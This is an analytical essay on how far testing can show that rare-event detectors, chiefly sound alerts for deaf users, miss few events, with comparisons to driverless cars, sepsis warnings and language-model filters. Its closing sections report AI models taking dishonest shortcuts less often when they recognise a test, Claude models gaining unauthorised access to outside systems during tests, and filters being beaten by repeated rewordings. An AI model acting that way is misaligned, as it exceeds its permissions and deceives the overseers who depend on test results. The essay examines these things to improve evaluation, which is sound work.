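All these figures treat the 27 clips as independent, but clips from one room share its echoes, its background noise and often the alarm itself. If the network fails on one of them, it will probably fail on others. Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect. For c clips from each place, with a correlation of ρ between results from the same place, it is

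design effect = 1 + (c − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of clips by the design effect gives the effective number of independent trials. The SoundWatch counts are consistent with nine clips of each sound from each of three places. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, so the 27 clips are equivalent to about eight independent trials. A perfect score would then give an upper limit of about 31% on the miss rate, three times the earlier figure.

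Jain and colleagues' description could also mean three clips from each of nine places, which would be better. The table compares several designs, all with a correlation of 0.3 and no misses.

| Places | Clips per place | Total clips | Effective trials | Upper limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 8 | 31% |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 10 | 26% |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 17 | 16% |
| 27 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 10.5% |
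| 100 | 3 | 300 | 188 | 1.6% |

Recording 300 clips in only three places adds little information for the effort, because the hundredth clip from a kitchen mostly repeats what the first few showed about that kitchen. The effective number of clips can never exceed the number of places divided by the correlation between clips from the same place, which here is 3 / 0.3 = 10. To show a miss rate below 1%, the tester would need at least 90 places even with unlimited clips from each, or 160 places with three clips from each.

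The correlation of 0.3 is a guess, and a test with no misses can't improve it, because researchers can't see whether misses cluster unless some occur. The safest design tests one alarm in each of 299 homes, which avoids the need to guess. The homes should also be a fair sample of users' homes. If the researchers recruit only colleagues with modern flats, the results will not cover basement alarms in old houses.

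### Counting misses in daily life

A field trial could include this variety, but it usually can't show how many alarms were missed. Ladkin and Littlewood's condition that the tester must notice every failure is especially hard to meet here, because a deaf user may never learn that a siren sounded. Suppose 100 sirens pass near one user, her watch alerts her to 75, and she learns of only five of the 25 it missed. She knows of 80 sirens and five misses, so she would estimate the miss rate at about 6% when it is 25%.

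To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues stored no continuous sound in the three-week SoundWatch trial, so nobody could later listen for sirens the app had missed. Nine of their ten participants liked the idea of a button for correcting wrong alerts. It would help researchers count false alarms and wrong labels, but it would appear only with an alert, so nobody could use it to report a missed sound. One participant said he would stop using it if he had to make more than two or three corrections an hour.

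The most direct remedy is a reference recorder that captures all sound while the user wears the watch. A hearing person later listens and marks each siren, and the researchers check which ones the watch reported. Ten people wearing recorders for 14 hours a day over three weeks would produce 2,940 hours of sound to review, including conversations with people who never agreed to take part. Skipping the quiet stretches would save time but might remove the faint sirens that the watch is most likely to miss.

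Hearing companions can note sirens as they happen, so no sound has to be stored. One SoundWatch participant did something similar when he asked his partner to check an alert for a duck or goose while driving. But companions get distracted and aren't always there. They may also react visibly to a siren, which would warn the user before the watch does and spoil the measurement of how she responds to the alert.

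Waiting for smoke alarms to go off on their own would take far too long. At one alarm per household every five years, 1,000 households would need about 18 months to produce 299 alarms. With a household's consent, researchers can instead set off its smoke alarm at a random time within an agreed month, then signal that there is no fire. They know exactly how many alarms sounded, so they can count every miss, even when nobody heard the alarm. One such test in each of 299 homes would cover real rooms, real alarms and phones in their usual places, including phones that are switched off or under a cushion.

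Sirens and horns are harder to plant. Playing them on a public road could confuse drivers, and a closed road lacks the traffic that makes them hard to recognise. For these sounds, researchers will probably have to compare the watch with something else that detects them.

### Checking one detector against another

A second automatic detector can do the listener's job more cheaply. The calculation, called capture-recapture, is the one biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is an estimate of the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time.

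In this case, the second batch consists of the sirens that the reference detector found. Suppose it recorded 60 sirens in a month, and the watch gave alerts for 45 of them. The watch's estimated recall is 45 / 60 = 75%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 85%. If the watch also correctly reported five sirens that the reference detector missed, making 50 in all, the estimated total number of sirens is

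50 × 60 / 45 ≈ 67.

Somebody still has to match the detections by time and check that they were real sirens. A bigger problem is that the calculation works only if the two detectors miss sirens independently. They probably don't, because a siren that is distant or hidden by the noise of a bus is hard for both to detect.

Suppose that 100 sirens passed and the reference detector found only the 60 loudest. The watch reported 45 of those 60 and five of the 40 fainter ones. Its true recall would be 50%, well below the whole interval of 62% to 85%. The researchers would see the same counts as before (60, 45 and five), so their data would not reveal the error. A longer trial would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure of 75%.

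Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same effect in programs that different teams write for the same task. An input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. In experiments they cite, combining such programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently.

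Using a different brand of detector may therefore not be enough. A reference that doesn't depend on sound at the user's wrist would be less likely to miss the same sounds as the watch. A linked smoke alarm could log when it sounded, and an ambulance could log when its siren was on and where it was. If the researchers can only record sound, they can put the recorder outside the user's clothing and have a person listen to a random sample of the stretches in which neither detector found anything. A few sirens in that sample would show that the estimate of 75% is too high.

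### How low a failure rate testing can show

Engineers in other fields often need failure rates far lower than one in a hundred. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester who ran one copy until it failed would expect to wait more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

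Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and projecting future improvement from the results. For one program, the projection met the target only after 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

They allow an exception for a system that receives inputs rarely and that a tester can run quickly. If an input arrives once a month in real use but takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time falls to 16 days. In this respect, smoke-alarm recognition is much easier to test than flight control. A laboratory could play 2,995 ten-second recordings in a little over eight hours. Most of the work would be collecting recordings from enough different homes.

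In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests practical, but say that the weak point may then be the test equipment or its method of deciding which answers are correct. For sound recognition, a few wrongly labelled clips could matter more than the size of the test. If three of 2,995 recordings labelled as alarms contain no alarm, a perfect device will appear to miss three.

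*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, applies the same zero-failure formula to miles driven. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Showing that they are 20% safer, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds if they really are, would take about 11 billion miles.

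Larger fleets can cover these distances much sooner. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, while Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need 400 years. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June. That is close to the 275 million, but the claim requires miles without a death, and the announcement doesn't include a count of fatal crashes.

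Researchers can measure common events with far fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have had about 203.

Apple and Google also have very large fleets, with phones near a huge number of alarms every day. But a missed alarm may leave no trace, whereas a car crash usually leaves damage and witnesses. Even for cars, Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported. Millions of hours of phone use without a reported miss would therefore show only that few people report misses.

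Measuring reliability is still worthwhile. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can do it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, he argues, so engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. A laboratory could realistically show that an app misses fewer than 1% of smoke alarms. That claim would be modest by aircraft standards, but no published test of a phone or watch described so far comes close to supporting it.

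### Can prior knowledge shorten the test?

Bayesian methods can allow a maker with good reason to trust its classifier to test it on fewer alarms. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate before the test, and update it with the results.

The prior can easily matter more than the test. Suppose a sceptic begins by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 27 alarms without a miss, she is 95% sure that the rate is below 10.1%, which is close to the ordinary limit. Suppose the maker starts as confident as if it had already seen 1,000 alarms without a miss, so it is 95% sure before the test that the rate is below 0.30%. The same 27 alarms lower its limit only to 0.29%.

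Littlewood and Strigini found the same in their 1993 paper. Without strong prior knowledge, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. An observer could conclude from such a test that the software has an even chance of running a million hours only if they more or less believed that before the test.

Conservative Bayesian methods try to limit the damage from an overconfident prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe that more evidence can raise confidence in a claim about reliability but will rarely remove all doubt. A conservative method asks an expert for only part of a prior and fills in the rest pessimistically. Suppose she is 90% sure that the miss rate is no more than 1%, and has no view on the remaining 10%. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 1% with probability 90%, and the device misses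 everything with probability 10%. The chance that it misses the next alarm is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

Twenty-seven alarms without a miss show that the device doesn't miss everything, and they lower the worst-case chance of a miss to about 1.1%, a large gain from a small test. If the expert had been 90% sure that the miss rate was no higher than 0.1%, the same 27 alarms would have lowered the worst case to about 0.24%. The method allows for the worst case wherever the expert is unsure, but its result still depends on her stated belief being right.

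She would also need grounds for the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its record. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2), if the projects are comparable and nobody knew anything about the method's success rate beforehand. A maker whose last eight classifiers had met the 1% target could claim a 90% chance for the ninth. But to know that the first eight had met the target, the maker would have needed to test each on hundreds of alarms.

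### After a software update

Makers change their apps every few months, and a change that improves recognition of one sound can worsen recognition of another. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount. On a strict view, the count of alarms without a miss goes back to zero with each new version. The same problem may apply to Waymo's 270 million miles, since the company is now on the sixth generation of its driving system.

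An average score doesn't show which sounds a system has started to miss after an update. Huang and colleagues replaced SoundWatch's network with Google's YAMNet after finding that YAMNet got about 13 more of the 540 clips right. YAMNet could have recognized 13 clips that the old network missed and lost none, or recognized 40 and lost 27, and those 27 could in principle have been all the sirens. A tester should therefore play the same recordings to both versions and list every alarm that the old version detected and the new one missed.

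If the laboratory has kept its recordings, it can run the full test on each new version overnight. But the recordings must stay secret. If developers train the classifier on the clips it missed, it may pass the next test because it has learned those clips, and the result will be weak evidence of how well it detects other alarms. Even when the recordings are secret, repeated attempts make it more likely that a version will pass by luck. A version with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of detecting all 299 alarms. If a maker submitted 20 such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The laboratory can reduce this risk by limiting attempts and regularly adding new recordings.

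Evidence from homes is much harder to collect again for each new version. If 1,000 households each have a real smoke alarm once in five years and the app changes every month, there will be about 17 alarms per version. Even if a version detected them all, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 16%. Collecting 299 alarms in a month would take about 18,000 households, so planted alarms are again more practical.

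Repeating every test after an update that changes only the colour of a menu would be wasteful, but it is hard to know which parts of the software affect recognition. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer was certain that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors jammed the signals, the program soon stopped working properly. Similarly, an update to a phone's battery management could change how often the microphone is on, even if the classifier stays the same.

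Users can also change an app's behaviour. In ProtoSound, adding an alarm can make the app miss a similar-sounding one that it used to recognise. A laboratory could test the app thoroughly before release and still not know how well it works after a user has changed it.

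## How other safety-critical AI is tested, and what carries over

Driverless cars, hospital warning software and the filters on language models also have to detect rare events, and missing one can cause serious harm. The table compares them with sound alerts.

| | Sound alerts | Driverless cars near emergency vehicles | Sepsis warnings | Language-model filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a miss | No correct alert for an alarm, siren or horn | The car fails to yield or stop | No useful warning for a patient with sepsis | The filter passes something it should block |
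| Who can find it | Often nobody | Police, fire crews, passengers, anyone who reviews the recordings | The hospital, from the patient's later record | The company, if it keeps and searches its logs |
| Conditions tested | Short clips, a few rooms and streets | Simulations, test tracks, public roads | Past patient records | Collections of written prompts |
| After release | Software updates, usually without a published miss rate | Investigations and recalls | Hospitals' own studies, retraining | New versions, log searches |

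### Driverless cars and emergency vehicles

Unlike a watch, a driverless car must get out of an ambulance's way after detecting it. In July, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Cars had entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke. The letter includes no count of incidents or encounters, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from it.

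NHTSA did not accept that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency". That term comes from ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for hazards that arise when the sensors work and the software runs as written, but the design can't cope with the situation. Developers who follow the standard test the hazardous situations they know about and search for ones they don't.

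Two other documents address parts of this process. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the product is safe enough. It also calls for the developer to keep checking that argument after release. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the AI components of road vehicles, including how developers choose training data. None of the three sets a maximum rate at which a car may miss sirens.

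A crash in San Francisco on 17 August 2023 shows that detection is only part of the task. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, entered a junction on a green light. A fire truck on an emergency call had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light and struck the taxi, injuring the passenger. By Cruise's account, the car detected the siren as soon as it rose above the background noise and identified the truck almost as soon as it came into view. But the truck's path was hard to predict because it was in the wrong lane, and the car braked too late to avoid a collision, though it would have passed a test of siren detection.

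Similar problems continued in 2026. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department reported that a Waymo taxi had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car holding back traffic. Days later, Waymo announced two recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles for driving into closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

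Waymo issued an earlier recall because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and that recall may not have worked. The company reported that it had finished installing a software fix by 17 November 2025. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix a year later because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. These reports don't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo's fleet was growing and people may have reported more incidents once they knew about the problem. To separate these explanations, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the taxis had encountered before and after the fix.

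### Lights, sirens and simulated ambulances

Cars can detect emergency vehicles by sight as well as sound. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find flashing blue lights in images from European roads. They point out that ambulances and police cars sometimes drive with lights but no siren, particularly at night. A deaf pedestrian's watch cannot detect those vehicles, however good its classifier is.

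The network's recall was 94.1% on 455 test images, and in road trials it detected lights up to 70 metres away, a distance an ambulance travelling at 80 km/h covers in about three seconds. The test images came from YouTube videos, many filmed by emergency-vehicle enthusiasts, so they probably show the vehicles more clearly than a car's own cameras would. However, the images contained 1,643 separately marked lights, and Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues count a vehicle as found if the network finds any one of its lights, so recall per vehicle could be higher than recall per light.

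Researchers can also simulate encounters that are too rare or dangerous to stage. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated seven types of encounter, such as an ambulance crossing a red light or passing between two queues of cars. Five AI models that interpret images and text were asked to label 105 videos as normal, near miss or collision. The published percentages imply that 74 videos were normal, 25 showed near misses and six showed collisions. They also imply the following counts.

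| Model | Overall accuracy | Near misses recognised | Collisions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.5% | 0 of 25 | 0 of 6 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5-8B | 49.5% | 0 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Blaifa-InternVL3.5-8B | 47.6% | 18 of 25 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 26.7% | 19 of 25 | 0 of 6 |
| LLaVA-Llama3-8B | 22.9% | 24 of 25 | 0 of 6 |

The most accurate model labelled every video normal, so anyone choosing between these models by accuracy would pick one that never gives a warning. The least accurate model recognised nearly all the near misses, but only because it labelled 104 of the 105 videos as near misses.

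Zhu and colleagues also tested programs that predict where nearby vehicles will be over the next five seconds, the step that Cruise's car had difficulty with. Assuming that each vehicle would keep its speed and direction gave an average error of 1.44 metres, compared with 1.88 metres for the best of seven trained programs. These programs had been trained on ordinary traffic, and Zhu and colleagues ran them without further training. The result is consistent with programs doing worse in unfamiliar conditions, but it rests on one simulated episode of each type, and the programs were given different amounts of data about past movement.

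SIREN-Bench contains no audio, despite its name. Its cameras and laser scanner are on the emergency vehicle, so it does not test whether an ordinary car would notice an ambulance coming up behind it. The five models tested are general-purpose, not the software in any driverless taxi.

### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it within hours. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sells software that repeatedly scores each patient's risk. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The results below are for a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

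| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

Epic's sepsis-warning software missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of its warnings were false. Its accuracy was about 80%, lower than the 93% it would have reached by never giving a warning. Moving the threshold could not have fixed this, because the scores poorly separated patients with sepsis from those without it. A randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

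Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested Epic's original model on 77,582 hospital stays. When they excluded scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model ranked patients little better than chance. Part of its apparent accuracy had relied on signs that doctors were already acting, such as test orders, and by then a warning is too late to help.

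Epic released a second version in 2022, recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients and making it rely less on antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Local training should reduce distribution shift, but it also means hospitals no longer share one model with one miss rate. A good result at a hospital in Michigan is then weak evidence about one in Texas, so each hospital has to run its own test.

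Hospitals usually know which patients had sepsis, including those the software missed, because staff record the diagnosis and treatment. The records are imperfect, since staff may overlook a mild case or disagree about when it began. Even so, an auditor can use them to count most misses without installing extra equipment, which nobody can do for a sound-recognition watch on a city street.

Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration completed in December 2024 lets the maker of an AI medical device describe its planned updates, and the tests each must pass, when it first seeks approval. The maker can then release those updates without applying again each time. Makers of sound-recognition apps could voluntarily publish a similar plan.

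### Filters on language models

Many companies use one classifier to screen users' requests to a language model and another to screen the model's answers. Like a sound-event classifier, each one scores its input and acts if the score passes a threshold. A miss is a harmful request or answer that the classifier lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it blocks. Users notice false alarms and complain about them.

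Safety filters for large language models can do much worse on prompts unlike those in public tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares filters' scores on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. One filter's score fell from 64.8 to 24.1, while the most stable filter's fell by 6.5 points. Developers may have trained a filter on the public prompts or close copies, which would inflate its score on them. The new set is small, but a fall of 40 points is too large to be due to chance.

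Scores also vary widely between established collections. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service scores 61.4, 37.8 and 12.1 on three of them. People disagree about what is harmful, so a filter can follow its own developer's rules correctly and still lose points under somebody else's. The differences in score therefore don't all come from unfamiliar wording. Tests of smoke-alarm recognition avoid this disagreement because an alarm is either sounding or not.

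Better training can help filters handle unfamiliar prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents a filter that learns to consider the case for and against blocking each prompt. It did best in five of six comparisons with filters trained on the same data, all tested on prompts from other collections. This is evidence that it loses less performance on unfamiliar prompts, but researchers had assembled those collections too, and real users may write very different prompts.

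### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate or explicitly require a separate miss rate for each dangerous event, so a provider might try to comply by stating a single average.

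Under other articles, the provider must choose its measures and thresholds before testing, collect performance data after the product is on sale, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The reporting duty is of little use for silent misses, because the deadline starts only when the provider learns of an incident.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

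The EU AI Act treats the three fields differently. Sepsis software is generally high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Cars remain under separate vehicle-approval law, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates that law. A language-model filter is not high-risk in itself, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate those models and report serious incidents. A sound-recognition app sold as a convenience probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

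### The argument from alarms to other systems

The experience with sound alerts suggests a general argument:

- Average accuracy can hide failures on the rare events that matter most.
- The conditions of a test differ from the conditions of use.
- The people who bear the misses often don't learn of them.
- Therefore, a test before release cannot by itself show that misses are rare in use.

The sepsis study and SIREN-Bench both support the point about averages. This fault is easy to fix, because a tester who has counted the errors can publish recall for each event. A release test that reported these figures might still not show that the miss rate is low in use.

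The difference between tests and use is the main support for the conclusion. Let u be the share of real events that occur in conditions the test did not cover, t the miss rate in the conditions it did cover, and x the miss rate in the rest. Then

miss rate in use = (1 − u) × t + u × x.

Suppose a large test shows that t is at most 1%, but 5% of real events occur in untested conditions. If nothing is known about x, it could be 100%, and the miss rate in use could be as high as

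0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%.

More trials of the same kind lower only t, so they can't bring the upper limit below 5%. Evidence from use can lower it further. For example, if a field study shows that x is at most 20%, the limit falls to about 2%.

Unseen misses prevent developers from using experience to correct the release test's results, though they don't make the test itself less accurate. A developer who hears about every miss can release a product with an uncertain miss rate and soon learn the true one. Without any such reports, the developer can keep believing the laboratory figure for years.

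### Alarms are simpler than most targets

One objection is that alarms are a special case. Smoke alarms follow a standard rhythm, and a laboratory could collect most types on sale. A driverless car may meet a police officer waving traffic through with a torch, and a language-model filter has to handle anything a person can write.

With smoke alarms, a tester can list the main conditions, such as the type of alarm, the distance and the background noise, and make u fairly small. With open-ended targets such as harmful requests, nobody knows how large u is. If release tests are not enough for smoke alarms, they are even less likely to be enough for harmful requests.

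The remedies transfer less well to prompt filters. Testing one alarm in each of 299 homes works because those homes can represent other homes. No sample of 299 prompts represents everything people will write, partly because some people are trying to get past the filter. If a filter misses one harmful prompt in 100, someone who tries 50 different wordings has about a 39% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^50), assuming the results are independent. Fires do not adapt to smoke alarms, but people can copy a wording that works, so the miss rate rises even though the filter has not changed.

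### Comparing an alert with no alert

A harder objection is that a high miss rate may not matter. A deaf pedestrian who keeps looking around is safer with a watch that alerts them to half of all horns than with no watch. On this view, a system should be judged by how many dangers it helps people notice that they would otherwise miss, and requiring very few misses could keep useful products off the market.

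In the sepsis study, Epic's software gave a warning for 843 patients with sepsis, but doctors had already treated most of them promptly. It identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. That is one such patient for every 38 warnings, so recall overstated the software's usefulness. For a deaf person, recall can instead understate how useful an alert is, because even an alert with modest recall may report sounds she would otherwise have missed.

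The objection is valid for systems that add to a person's own attention, but not for a driverless taxi, which has no driver to notice an ambulance it misses. A filter is somewhere in between, since the language model may refuse a harmful request that the filter lets through.

But a release test can't measure the added benefit either, because that benefit depends on how people behave once they have the system. Adams and colleagues came closer to measuring it in a 2022 study of TREWS, another sepsis warning system, in five American hospitals. Among patients whom the system identified before treatment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a doctor or nurse confirmed the warning within three hours. The study was not randomised, so faster staff or clearer symptoms could explain some of the difference. A trial that switched warnings on in some wards and off in others would give a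 firmer answer.

### Better records in other fields

Misses are much less likely to go unseen in other safety-critical AI than in sound alerts. A driverless car records its surroundings, and the people it obstructs are often police officers or fire crews who can report it. Hospitals have patients' records, and AI companies can store what their models did and search it later.

These sources are better, but they still have gaps. In May, the trade body Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) commented on the US order that covers crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. A car that delays an ambulance by a minute without touching it may cause a death without triggering a crash report. Recordings help only if somebody watches them. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) relays accounts from former Tesla workers who labelled video from the company's cars. They described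 cars that "would not pull over for emergency vehicles". These accounts are second-hand and include no numbers, but they suggest that staff may see misses that outsiders don't.

Stored logs let testers search again for failures, though a search can still miss some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. The company later discovered that the scan had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic could correct its first count within weeks because it had kept the transcripts. The SoundWatch trial stored no continuous sound, so nobody can go back and find any sirens that the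 watches missed.

A search can still miss things, and its miss rate is hard to measure. To test a program that looks for cheating by AI models, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it on examples that staff had found by hand. AISI treats the program's counts as minimums, which is sensible because cases that people can find by hand are probably easier for a program to find too.

How far better records weaken the argument therefore depends on how well somebody uses them. At modest cost, a city could compare the logged routes of its ambulances, and the times their sirens were on, with the routes of driverless taxis. That would give the number of encounters and of failures to yield, and so a miss rate, which NHTSA's letter could not provide. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announces that the agency has started work on performance standards for driverless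 cars, and such a count would be a useful basis for one.

### Systems that may recognise a test

A sound classifier gives the same recording the same score in a test as in real use. Its test results can still mislead because the test sounds differ from real ones, but testers can reduce that problem by making the recordings more realistic. An advanced language model may also infer from the details of a task that it is being tested, and then behave differently.

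AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the changes came faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

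Anthropic's own audit counted only transcripts where signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a choice it made, a stricter measure than whether the model considered that it might be in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic says very little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

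In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to take a dishonest shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). If a model recognised every test and reacted as Fable 5.2 did here, the measured rate would be about a fifth of the true one, and a larger test would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

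A test could also overstate the danger if the model believes nothing is real, because it may then take actions that it would avoid in ordinary use. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when in fact Claude was connected to real systems.

This objection limits what we can learn about frontier models from sound alerts, but it is no reason to trust release tests more. It identifies a source of error that larger samples and more realistic recordings do not remove. Most filters resemble the sound classifier, since they do one narrow task and have no obvious way to benefit from behaving well in a test. For frontier models, peralice's design is a good start. Testers can run the same task with and without signs that it is a test, and report the difference alongside the average.

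### Which lessons survive

Publishing recall for each dangerous event is useful in all these fields, and testers usually have the counts already. It is also useful to list the conditions a test covered and estimate how much real use falls outside them. For example, testers of a siren detector might state that the test included no vehicles beyond 50 metres, and testers of a filter might state which languages the prompts were in.

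Every field also needs a way to find misses after release, but the best method differs. Sound alerts need planted alarms or a separate recorder, because otherwise there is no record of what they missed. Hospitals already have records but need staff time to audit them, and driverless cars need outside data on the emergency vehicles they met. For frontier models, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that evaluation before release is still necessary, but that control should depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling.

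The sample sizes do not carry over so easily. A perfect score on smoke alarms in 299 fairly chosen homes is good evidence about other homes, but the same score on 299 prompts is weak evidence about a filter that people are trying to defeat. It is even weaker evidence about a model that may have detected that the prompts were a test.
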